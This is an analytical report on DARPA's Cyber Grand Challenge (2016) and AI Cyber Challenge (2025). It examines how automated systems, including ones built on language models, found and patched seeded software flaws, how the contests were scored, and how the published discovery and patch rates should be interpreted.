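# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge: how many software flaws machines found and patched

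## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: how machines found and patched flaws, and how they fared

The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge were competitions in which computer systems searched software for security flaws and repaired what they found, without human help during the run. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised both. The first ended in August 2016 with a one-day tournament in Las Vegas. The second ran from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source software, and the competing systems used large language models, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest.

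In both challenges, a machine had to find a flaw in software it had never seen, prove that the flaw was real, and repair the program without breaking it. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) calls such a machine a cyber reasoning system.

Both contests relied on seeded flaws, which the organisers put into the software on purpose. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so a tool that finds ten may have found nearly all of them or hardly any. With planted flaws, the organisers know the total. If they plant 100 and a system finds 60 and repairs 40, its discovery rate is 60% and its patch rate is 40%, because both are measured against the 100 planted. These rates depend heavily on how hard the planted flaws are. In 2016 DARPA wanted difficulty to range "from challenging to beyond state-of-the-art", according to the instructions to the programs' authors, which are reproduced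 in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, an archive of the contest's software and results.

### Finding, proving and patching a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. For example, a small network service might set aside 16 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copy in whatever name arrives without checking its length. If someone sends 40 bytes, the first 16 fill the reserved space and the other 24 overwrite whatever lies next to it, which may include the address of the instruction the program will run next. This is called a buffer overflow. It can crash the program, and an attacker who constructs the message carefully can control what the program does next.

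The 40-byte message is a proof of vulnerability, an input that anyone can replay to reproduce the fault. A contest with thousands of submissions needs such proofs because with them no expert has to judge whether each warning is right.

One way to find the message is fuzzing, which runs the program on very many automatically varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. Fuzzing is fast and works on fairly large programs. But if the service copies the name only when the message begins with four particular bytes, a fuzzer that varies those bytes blindly has about one chance in 4.3 billion per try of getting them right. Symbolic execution handles that case better. It treats the input as a set of unknowns, works through the program, and records the condition at each branch, such as the first byte having a certain value or the length being greater than 16. A solver then computes an input that meets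 all the conditions. It is slower than fuzzing, and it bogs down in large programs. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the group that came third, describes a system that passed inputs back and forth between the two methods. Every finalist used the open-source fuzzer AFL.

A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case a length check before the copy. Rejecting every name would also stop the attack, but it would break the service, so a contest has to test whether the patched program still works as well as whether it is secure.

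### The qualifier of June 2015

DARPA considerably simplified the environment the machines worked in. The programs were small network services, written for the contest in C or C++, each with at least one memory flaw that a message over the network could trigger. Competitors got only the compiled binary, the machine code without the human-readable source. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA made for the contest, with seven system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system) and no file storage. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplicity, more than anything else, made the contest possible with the technology of the time.

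According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, 104 teams registered in 2014 and 28 took part in the qualifier, where their systems had 24 hours to work through 131 programs containing 590 known flaws. Together, the teams fixed all 590, meaning that at least one system fixed each flaw. The Verge reported in July 2015 that the best single team patched 261, or 44%. DARPA's own summary gives only the combined result.

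The systems also found flaws in fewer programs than the pooled 100% suggests. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), by the group that ran the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, reports that together they found flaws in "more than 99" of 131 programs, or about three quarters. A machine can fix a flaw it never found, as Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) shows. This security company's system found flaws in 65 programs, the second-best result of any team, yet it successfully patched 94. Its generic patch added a check to every memory access the system could not prove safe, whether or not there was a flaw.

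Of those 94 patched programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some of them, and 8 no longer worked. The patched programs also ran slowly. The company expected to score 106 and place second, based on its own measurements. DARPA measured a score of 21.36, which put the company in ninth place, and only seven teams advanced.

Scoring in the qualifier used the organisers' list of flaws. Each program's author had supplied proofs for the flaws they had planted, and a system whose patch stopped none of these proofs scored zero for that program. According to *House Rules*, the organisers' paper on the scoring (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), a system could earn up to 4 points per program with a perfect patch and a working proof, 2 with the patch alone, and nothing for a proof alone or for returning the program unchanged.

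### How the final worked

The final took place on 4 August 2016 and lasted a little over nine hours. Seven systems, disconnected from outside networks, competed on a stage in 96 rounds of about five minutes each. The organisers supplied 82 programs on a fixed schedule, around 15 at a time. Every system ran its own copy of each program, could replace that copy with a patched one, and could send proofs of vulnerability against its six rivals' copies.

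The 2014 rules had left the final's scoring for later. DARPA's *World’s First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the brochure for the event, gives three components, which the referee multiplied together for each program in each round:

- Availability, from 0 to 1: how well the program still worked and how little the patch had slowed or swollen it.
- Security, 1 or 2: 2 if no rival's proof succeeded against the program in that round, 1 if any did.
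- Evaluation, from 1 to 2: 1 plus the share of the six rivals against whom the system's own proof succeeded.

The product was then multiplied by 100, for a maximum score of 400. Suppose a system patched a program in an earlier round and the patch lowered availability to 0.95. If no rival breaks in and the system's own proof works against two of its six rivals, the system scores 0.95 × 2 × (1 + 2/6) × 100, or about 253 points. A system that left the program alone and attacked nobody got 200 points if no rival broke in and 100 if one did.

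Patching lost points under this rule because a replacement took the program offline for a full round. The program scored zero for that round, while rivals downloaded the new version and looked for holes in it. Patching before any attack therefore lost a team about 200 points at once and saved it 100 in each later round in which a rival would otherwise have got in. The team needed two such rounds to break even, and more if the patch slowed the program by over 5%, the threshold for penalties. DARPA meant the offline round to mimic real downtime.

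In the final, a system's security score depended entirely on whether its rivals exploited its programs. Price and colleagues explain that the organisers dropped their own proofs of vulnerability because these were unlikely to work once systems began swapping in new binaries. A program with an unrepaired seeded flaw counted as fully secure as long as no other machine exploited it, so the final has no patch rate comparable to the 2025 contest's.

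### What the final counted

The seven systems together proved a flaw in 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%. Price and colleagues report this figure, as does Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, in a mailing-list message that Stortz (2017) quoted when replying in *DARPA CGC Recap*. Eagle added that in at least five of the 20 programs the machines had found flaws the programs' writers never intended, and that most of the flaws were stack overflows, similar to the example above.

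The 24% is a share of programs, not a discovery rate for flaws, because a program could contain several seeded flaws and some successes came through unplanned ones. It also understates how much the machines found, because the final required a harder proof than the qualifier, where a crash was enough. A proof in the final had to either crash the program with chosen values in the instruction pointer and one other register, which amounts to taking control of it, or read four bytes from a protected page of memory. Team Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, identified exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 of them into exploits, partly because a stray line of code disabled a whole class of exploits.

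The table gives each system's final score. It also gives Team Shellphish's counts of the programs on which the system succeeded against at least one rival and the programs on which at least one rival succeeded against it.

| System (team) | Points | Programs exploited | Programs on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
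| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and lost the fewest, but came third. Its builders had assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier, so they patched nearly everything. The system produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs but had to withdraw 17 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. It submitted 107 replacement binaries, second only to Galactica's 108. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to the downtime alone, and that it would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched each program only after attacking it.

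Because so few attacks succeeded, a system that did nothing would have placed third, by two estimates. fuzyll (2016), a blogger who worked through DARPA's raw data, calculated that it would have scored 258,500 points. Team Shellphish, which counted a program as lost in every round after its first exploitation, got 255,678. Both figures may be too high, since some systems may have held back proofs that would have worked only on an unpatched copy. Still, they indicate that the total scores are a poor measure of skill. fuzyll's figures also imply that any team's proof succeeded in only about 260 of the 1,422 program-rounds (one program in play for one round), or 18%. Mayhem's winning total was 47% of the theoretical maximum.

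The scores below first place were also noisy. Team Shellphish found that average availability in a program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, ranged from 0.982 for their own system to 0.9985 for Jima. Differences that small were enough to change the ranking from second place down.

A system could also defend a program successfully without identifying its flaw. DARPA had hoped that penalties for extra memory and processor time would push systems towards narrow repairs of the actual mistake. But to make measurement easier, the organisers had padded the small programs with an embedded document and an unnecessary calculation over it. Price and colleagues recount that teams learned they could remove this padding and use the memory and processor time this freed for generic defences.

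Some of the programs re-created famous flaws. Systems found and patched versions of Heartbleed, Slammer and a sendmail bug in under five minutes each, according to *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a talk by a leader of the second-placed team. Davidson also acknowledges that the machines missed many vulnerabilities. On the night, Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, claimed only a "clear proof of principle" and compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight, which covered only a short distance (*"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, DARPA, 2016).

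### Mayhem's win and its breakdown

Mayhem came out of more than a decade of program-analysis research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It relied mainly on symbolic execution but also used fuzzing. According to *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (Musca, 2016), it could repair a program in two ways. It could redirect execution to a safe replacement by inserting a jump just before the suspicious code, or it could recompile the whole program.

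Mayhem was more reluctant to patch than its rivals, and patched only ten programs in the whole final. Alex Rebert, the team's captain, explained the reasoning to Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast. Mayhem estimated whether a rival was likely to exploit a program soon. If it had found the flaw itself within seconds, others probably would too, so it patched the program. Otherwise it tended to leave the program alone. It also sent rivals inputs that crashed their programs but could not capture anything, to try to make them lose points on patches they did not need.

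For half the game this worked very well. By round 49 Mayhem had exploited ten programs, more than any other system at that stage. Then its attacks all but stopped. The team reported a problem in round 67. According to the referees' record, DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), Mayhem was still sending proofs at that point, but for programs that had already left the game, one of them 17 rounds earlier. The referees paused play, tested their own equipment and found nothing wrong. In round 81 Walker agreed to let the team restart the machine if all the other teams consented, but they voted no. The referees noted in round 86 that Mayhem was still uploading valid patches, and it got a proof accepted in round 95, the final round. The team never established the cause. Its members suspect a backlog of data that the system could not process fast enough, perhaps because a disk was failing.

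Mayhem won anyway because of its early lead. According to the round-by-round scores that fuzyll extracted, it had earned 145,014 points through round 49, about 9,500 more than Xandra. From round 50 to the end, the broken Mayhem earned 125,028 points, close to the 125,300 that a system doing nothing would have earned. So few attacks were succeeding that doing nothing scored nearly as well as playing, and Xandra, working normally, gained only about 1,500 points on Mayhem in those rounds. In Davidson's breakdown of the whole final, Mayhem ranks sixth of seven in attack, sixth in defence and first in availability.

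Mayhem was the strongest system while it ran, or close to it. By round 49, Mechanical Phish had captured slightly more flags (206 to 185), but from fewer programs. Mayhem's final margin was due in large part to a scoring rule that heavily penalized patches in a game where most flaws went unexploited.

### Against human teams at DEF CON

The next day Mayhem became the first machine to enter the Capture the Flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city, where it faced 14 teams of human experts. "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," Walker said in DARPA's (2016) announcement.

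Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, behind the next team's 73,368, according to the official results from LegitBS (2016). The winner, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, a team with Carnegie Mellon roots, had 113,555. LegitBS noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

The narrow gap at the bottom of the standings is weak evidence of how the machine compared with the human teams, because the organisers had redesigned their contest around the machine. All the programs ran on DECREE, teams sent patches and proofs to a central server instead of attacking each other directly, and every patch became public, as in the worked example that LegitBS (2016) published beforehand. If the scoring also resembled DARPA's, a good part of every team's total came from keeping its programs running. The human teams also had to learn a platform that Mayhem's builders had worked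 with for two years.

Other changes put Mayhem at a disadvantage. DARPA's final had 82 programs of mixed difficulty, while DEF CON had perhaps a dozen, all of them very hard, members of both teams told Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, another episode of the podcast. DARPA would not release its server software, so the contest used a newly written imitation, which swapped the sender and receiver labels on the recorded network traffic. Human players noticed and mentally corrected the labels. Mayhem could not interpret the data, which mattered because players learn a good deal about a hard program by watching what others send to it. Rebert spent much of a night fixing the problem by hand, after which the system found a few more crashes. The rules allowed such help, so Mayhem's score partly reflects human work. LegitBS also noticed during the contest that its system was not re-running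 proofs in later rounds, although it had told some teams that it would, and recalculated the scores afterwards.

Mayhem did earn some respect from its opponents. PPP's players copied several of its patches, partly because they could trust a machine not to have hidden a back door in them. They also found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. They could use it to crash the program but thought it too awkward to develop into a full exploit. One of them, the well-known hacker George Hotz, was still working on it when Mayhem's finished exploit arrived.

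## Counting the flaws found and patched in the 2025 final

The cyber reasoning systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had the same job as those in 2016, but they worked on real open-source software and had its source code. DARPA ran the contest with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Seven of the 42 teams in the August 2024 semifinal reached the final. Their systems began the scored round on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August.

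### The task

The scored round lasted 142.7 hours, almost six days, during which the teams could not touch their systems. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model credits. According to *SoK*, the 48 scored challenges contained 63 seeded flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones. A few of the 63 were real flaws that the organisers already knew about.

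Each challenge was a copy of an open-source project. The 24 projects ranged from libexif, a photo-metadata library of 16,000 lines, to Wireshark, a network analyser of 4.9 million lines. DARPA said the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, but that figure seems to include the same projects several times. The project sizes in *SoK* add up to about 9.6 million lines, excluding comments and blank lines. About half of those lines are in Wireshark, which appeared in seven challenges.

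Sixteen challenges were full scans, in which a system had 12 hours to search a whole code base. The other 32 were delta scans, in which it had six hours to find a flaw introduced by one change. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, explains that flaws already present in the older code earned no points in a delta scan. Up to eight challenges ran at once.

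The organisers supplied harnesses, small programs that each feed test inputs to one part of the software. Most came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the software fail, for example by crashing, when fed through a harness. As in the 2015 qualifier of the Cyber Grand Challenge, the system did not have to show that an attacker could take control. Five further challenges had no harnesses, and the organisers did not score them.

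One project was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's lead developer, describes some of the flaws planted in it. For one, the organisers added code that copied a field from a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking the field's length, the same mistake as in the 16-byte example from the previous section. The developer was puzzled by a curl challenge listed with zero vulnerabilities. It was one of several challenges that the organisers left without planted flaws to see whether the systems would find real ones.

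The systems also had to judge 13 warnings of the kind that code-checking tools produce. Eight were correct and five were false.

### The scoring

Points for a proof or a patch shrank over time, to half their initial value at the deadline. The time factor was:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × length of the challenge)

*SoK* gives the other rules as follows:

- A proof of a flaw earned 2 × the time factor.
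- A patch earned 6 × the time factor.
- A correct judgement on a warning earned 1 × the time factor, counted from when the warning went out.
- A bundle, in which a system stated which of its findings belonged to the same flaw, earned half the combined points of the proof and patch it linked. Linking a warning to the proof added 1 point, and linking it to the patch added 2. If any link was wrong, the system lost the bundle's points instead of gaining them.
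- The sum for each challenge was multiplied by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of the system's counted submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a system in a six-hour delta scan submits a valid proof after 30 minutes and a valid patch after 45 minutes, and pairs them correctly. The proof's time factor is 0.5 + 5.5/12, or 0.958, so it earns 2 × 0.958, or 1.92 points. The patch earns 6 × 0.9375, or 5.63. The bundle adds half of their sum, 3.77, for a total of about 11.3 points. If only half of the system's counted submissions in that challenge were accurate, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375 and the total falls to 10.6.

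The accuracy penalty was therefore mild unless a system was wrong most of the time. A system with 20% accuracy would have lost 41% of its points. Still, the penalty decided second place. Theori, a security company, lost 16.3 points to it and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which lost only 0.6. The prize was $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third.

The organisers tested each patch against their own proofs and those from all seven teams, then reviewed the patches by hand. A patch that stopped only the team's own proof could therefore fail. Superfluous patches counted as inaccurate but duplicate proofs did not, so a system could send hundreds of proofs for one flaw without harming its accuracy.

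### The correction from 70 to 63

DARPA first announced a total of 70 seeded flaws. In the slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, its programme manager, Andrew Carney, reported that the systems had together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the total to 63 but left the other counts unchanged, which raises the discovery rate to 86% and the patch rate to 68%. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) attributes the correction only to a "further review" by the competition's administrator. The new total is well supported, since *SoK* draws on the organisers' database and lists all 63 flaws individually.

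Many press accounts still give the old figures. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported 77% and 61%. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives 59% and 43%, which don't match the pooled counts under either total. The 43 may be the number of patched flaws, mistaken for a percentage.

DARPA's corrected page contains another error. It gives the share patched as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 flaws patched were 68% of all 63 seeded flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found. The page repeats the error for the semifinal's 25%, which is also a share of all seeded flaws.

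In the semifinal, the systems searched five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. They found 22 seeded flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Carney's slides give the total number of seeded flaws as 59.

| Round | Seeded flaws | Found | Patched | Discovery rate | Patch rate | Patched, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 59 | 22 | 15 | 37% | 25% | 68% |
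| Final, 2025, as first announced | 70 | 54 | 43 | 77% | 61% | 80% |
| Final, 2025, corrected | 63 | 54 | 43 | 86% | 68% | 80% |

The two 68% figures in the table have different denominators. In 2024 the systems patched 68% of the flaws they found, and in 2025 they patched 68% of all seeded flaws.

The discovery rate more than doubled between the rounds, while the share of found flaws that the systems patched rose much less. If that share had stayed at its 2024 level of 68%, the 2025 patch rate would still have reached 58%, so most of the rise in the patch rate came from finding more flaws to patch. The improvement in patching found flaws is uncertain, because two or three more patches in 2024 would have raised that round's share to about 80% too. The flaws, rules and budgets also differed between the rounds, so the rise does not reflect better systems alone.

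### What single systems achieved

The rates above count a flaw as found or patched if at least one system did so. No single system came close to 86%. The winner, Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, found 43 flaws, according to Kim and colleagues. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system found 28 and patched 19. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, a university team that came fourth, found 28 and patched 14, according to Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*. Theori's system found 34, according to TechNode Global's *Theori Wins $1.5 Million Prize at DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*.

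*SoK* lists each team's counted submissions and the share that were accurate. Multiplying the two reproduces all of these counts and gives the missing ones, including 31 patches for Team Atlanta and 20 for Theori. The table also lists each team's spending on computing and language models during the round.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Flaws patched | Spending | Spending per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
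| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 | $1,400 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 | $900 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 | $2,700 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 | $2,100 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 | $1,000 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

These team totals are not quite comparable with DARPA's 54 and 43, because they can include real flaws as well as seeded ones. Sheng and colleagues say that six of their 28 were real, which leaves 22 seeded flaws, or 35% of the 63. Team Atlanta also says it contributed six real flaws. If all six are among its 43, it found 37 of the seeded flaws, or 59%. If none are, it found 68%. Kim and colleagues give 61% because they divide 43 by the old total of 70. Their figure is easily confused with the patch rate that DARPA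 first announced for all teams combined, which was also 43 out of 70.

The pooled patch rate overstates even more what a user could expect from one system. Team Atlanta's 31 patches would amount to at most 49% of the seeded flaws, while all seven systems together patched 68%. A user would have to run all seven and combine their patches to get the pooled result.

A system's score is a poor guide to how many flaws it found. 42-b3yond-6ug's system found 41, two fewer than the winner's, but came sixth because it had only three successful patches. The team blames a bug in how the system submitted patches. Three other teams each found 28 flaws but scored from 135.9 to 219.4. Patches and correct bundles made up most of the difference, which fits DARPA's aim to reward repairs more than discoveries.

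### Real flaws

In August 2025 DARPA reported that the systems had also found 18 real flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java, and supplied 11 patches. All 11 were for Java code, according to Carney's slides, and the systems produced three of them without first proving the flaw. The maintainers of one project had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws.

The later *SoK* counts 25 real flaws in ten projects, of which the systems patched 12. *Hack to the Future*, an account by Woeste, a staff member of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, counts 27 candidates. The fund oversaw how the flaws were reported to the projects, and the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 for the fund. None of these sources explains why the counts differ. DARPA's count came before the checking was finished, and in the slides Carney promised more information once it was.

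The total is unknown, so these counts can't be used to calculate a discovery rate. They are also a poor guide to how severe the flaws were. Of the 25 in *SoK*, 15 were in Java code, and 13 of those were in two libraries for reading documents, Apache PDFBox and Apache POI. Most made the program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker can usually use such a flaw to stop a program but not to take it over. The ten C flaws included a memory leak and four integer overflows, in which a calculation gives a number too large for its variable. A heap buffer overflow in curl and a stack buffer overflow in Wireshark were potentially more serious. Neither *SoK* nor Woeste gives severity ratings.

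Some of the findings turned out not to be security problems. Woeste explains that POI's maintainers tell users to expect any kind of exception when processing documents, so they do not count an input that only causes an exception as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the flaws, but the project had not fixed it. Woeste names six affected projects, which account for only ten of the 25 flaws in *SoK* and do not include PDFBox or POI.

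Disclosure was slow, and in October 2025 curl's lead developer was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans. *SoK* (2026) says that the organisers had reported all the real flaws to the maintainers and that work on the unpatched ones continued. Some projects fixed flaws before the reports reached them. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects their harnesses, and fuzzing with these found the same bugs. In several cases the maintainers received a machine-written patch with the report, but Woeste does not say how many they adopted.

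### Cost and speed

DARPA put the average cost "per competition task" at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading. Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost per successful proof, patch, judgement on a warning, or bundle, so a single flaw could count as three or four successes for each team. A reader would probably take a task to be one challenge, which cost each team about $1,070 on average, given that the seven teams spent $359,000 in total on 48 scored challenges.

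Even that definition does not explain the $152 figure. At $152 per success, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, but the accurate submissions in *SoK* add up to only about 430, which would cost roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicate proofs. After part of Lacrosse's system crashed, that system alone sent more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw.

A bug bounty usually pays for one distinct flaw, so spending per distinct flaw is a fairer comparison. For the pooled result, this was about $6,600 per seeded flaw found and $8,300 per seeded flaw patched. These figures are high partly because they often include several systems' spending on the same flaw. Running only one of the six systems that found more than one flaw would have cost between about $900 and $2,700 per flaw, counting real flaws as well as seeded ones, but would have found fewer flaws.

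These amounts cover only the computing and language models used during the scored round, not the engineers who built the systems or the people who checked the results. According to Kim and colleagues, each team also received $100,000 in computing and $150,000 in language-model credits for development. Each finalist had also won $2 million in the semifinal.

DARPA also reported that the teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. DARPA does not say whether the clock started when a challenge opened or when a system proved the flaw, or whether the average includes patches that failed. Flaws that no system patched cannot raise the average. The teams' strategies also affected it. Shellphish's system waited at least an hour before submitting patches so that it could choose the smallest set that covered all its proofs.

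The 45 minutes also end when the system submits a patch, before any maintainer has reviewed it or any user has installed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a speaker as saying that patching software in healthcare takes 491 days on average. That figure probably includes installing the fix, so most of the delay may come from steps that the contest did not test.

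## What the 2025 rates measure: difficulty, reliability and correct patches

The final's corrected rates, 86% of seeded flaws found and 68% patched, are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the flaws were, whether the systems kept running for six days, and how strictly the organisers judged a patch. The best evidence on these points is in the revised version of *SoK*. Its 23 authors had the organisers' database and repeated parts of the task with simpler tools. They are not neutral, since eleven are at Georgia Tech, the home of Team Atlanta, and others belong to two more finalist teams or to Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organise the contest.

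### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

All seven systems ran fuzzers on many processors at once. Five of them also used language models to find flaws by reading the source code, picking out suspicious places and trying to create an input that would trigger a fault there. The models wrote short Python scripts to generate these inputs instead of writing them directly, which makes it easier to get lengths and encodings right.

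If a model's input reached the suspicious code but did not crash it, the fuzzers could vary that input until something failed. In three systems, the fuzzers also reported which parts of the program they had reached, so that the model could work on the rest. The other two systems, from 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzing for their proofs and used language models mainly to write good starting inputs.

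Team Atlanta included any technique that found something its other techniques missed. Its system ran several kinds of fuzzer, a form of symbolic execution and language-model agents in parallel, with shared inputs. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, compared the finalists' designs in *AIxCC finals* (2025). As far as it knew, only Team Atlanta used a model it had trained further itself, a small Llama model specialised in C code.

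*All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain* describes a much simpler system than Team Atlanta's. Its only addition to ordinary parallel fuzzing was a set of 23 strategies for prompting language models, each a separate script with few dependencies. AI wrote over 90% of the code. The system found 28 flaws, compared with 43 for Team Atlanta's.

For patching, all seven systems used roughly the same loop:

1. Diagnose the cause of the crash, from the crash report and the surrounding code. Four systems made this a separate step.
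2. Have a language model write a patch.
3. Validate the patch by rebuilding the program, replaying the proof and running the project's own tests. If anything fails, return the error to the model and try again.
4. Check that the patch does not repeat an earlier one, then submit it.

Team Atlanta ran eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Fuzzing Brain used a single agent design. 42-b3yond-6ug skipped the project's tests. Shellphish also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to see whether it still crashed. Three systems, including Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's, also submitted some patches for flaws they suspected but had not proved.

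### How hard the flaws were to find

*SoK* measured what older technology could do alone by running plain parallel fuzzing on the contest's software. It gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the experiment three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 seeded flaws, or 54%.

| Language | Seeded flaws | Plain fuzzing found | Only the finalists found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
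| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

A technique that needs no language model could have found 32 of the 54 seeded flaws that the finalists found. The finalists' contribution is clearer from the 29 seeded flaws that this technique could not find. They found 22 of those, or 76%.

The organisers deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find. According to AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, the notes on a challenge built from the Linux component systemd, all four of its flaws were "trivially fuzzable". These flaws tested whether a system could tell similar crashes apart and repair the right thing. Even so, only five of the seven teams scored for a proof in that challenge, and only three for a patch. Another five of the 63 flaws were the same mistake repeated in one large function of shadowsocks, a network proxy. Some systems recognised the pattern and patched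 copies they had never triggered, so neither rate comes from 63 independent tests.

The fuzzing baseline had an advantage over the finalists because each harness had its own processors, while the competing systems had to divide theirs among up to eight challenges at once. But the results of 42-b3yond-6ug suggest that fuzzing was just as productive in the contest. That system spent only about $1,100 on language models and found 41 flaws. It earned 49.1 points for proofs in C, nearly as many as Team Atlanta's 52.6.

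The order was different in Java, where Theori and Fuzzing Brain, whose designs relied heavily on language models, earned the most points for proofs, with 31.6 and 29.7, while 42-b3yond-6ug had 21.1. Java prevents most of the memory errors that make C programs crash on malformed input, so many of the planted Java flaws needed more specific input to trigger them. Random variation rarely produces, for example, a file name in an archive that makes the program write outside the intended folder.

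Language models also helped with C code that requires input in a strict format. In one curl challenge, the organisers planted a flaw behind a protocol in which every field starts with its type and length. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random usually makes the stated length wrong, so the program rejects the message before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the parsing code and write a script that fills in the correct lengths. Several finalists' systems also handled programs that accept only compressed or specially encoded data.

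Fifteen of the 22 additional flaws were in delta scans, where the system was given the change that had introduced the flaw. Those changes were 163 to 1,407 lines long, short enough for a language model to examine closely. Only seven of the 22 were in full scans, although full scans contained 33 of the 63 seeded flaws. The contest is therefore better evidence that language models can check new changes than that they can search a large, old code base for flaws that fuzzing misses.

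#### The flaws that nobody found

The two C flaws that neither the finalists nor plain fuzzing found were harder versions of the curl flaw above. One required a system to reproduce a series of bit operations on its input. The other required it to encrypt the input with AES, a standard cipher, using a key written in the source code, and then convert the result to text. The organisers rated this second flaw's difficulty as "maniac" in their notes. According to *SoK*, the systems failed because of hallucination, with the models repeatedly getting the calculations wrong. A short script calling a standard encryption library would have done the AES calculation, so the systems probably failed because they lacked the right tools or didn't tend to use them.

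The finalists also never triggered four flaws in PDFBox. Several of the flaws planted there made the program loop forever or run out of memory, and the easier ones kept fuzzers from reaching the harder ones. Once a fuzzer had found one endless loop, it kept running into that same loop. A system could have patched the first flaw and then continued searching, but none did.

Tim Allison, who wrote these flaws, explains in AIxCC's *Lemon Aquarium* that he produced some of the proofs fairly easily, but with a custom harness and custom starting files that the competitors did not have. He also thought that static analysis, which examines code without running it, should find one of the flaws easily, although fuzzing would struggle. A system that noticed such a flaw but could not trigger it through the supplied harnesses got no credit for finding it, so the discovery rate counts only flaws that were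 proved.

### Systems that stopped working

*PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents, points out that teams could not touch their systems during the scored round, so a single failure could stop a system for the rest of the round.

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems scored well at first but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth phases. The likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge in the third phase, whose compiled files needed about 1 TB of disk space. Theori's system also seems not to have cleaned up after earlier challenges, since it was still querying language models about one from the first phase. These explanations are *SoK*'s best guesses, because the teams uploaded only part of their logs.

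Other teams had failures too. The submission bug at 42-b3yond-6ug left it with 14.2 points for patches, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.0. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, which ended the system's useful work. On the challenges built from Apache POI, even the winning system kept signalling that it was running but did nothing else. No finalist patched any of the seven flaws seeded in POI.

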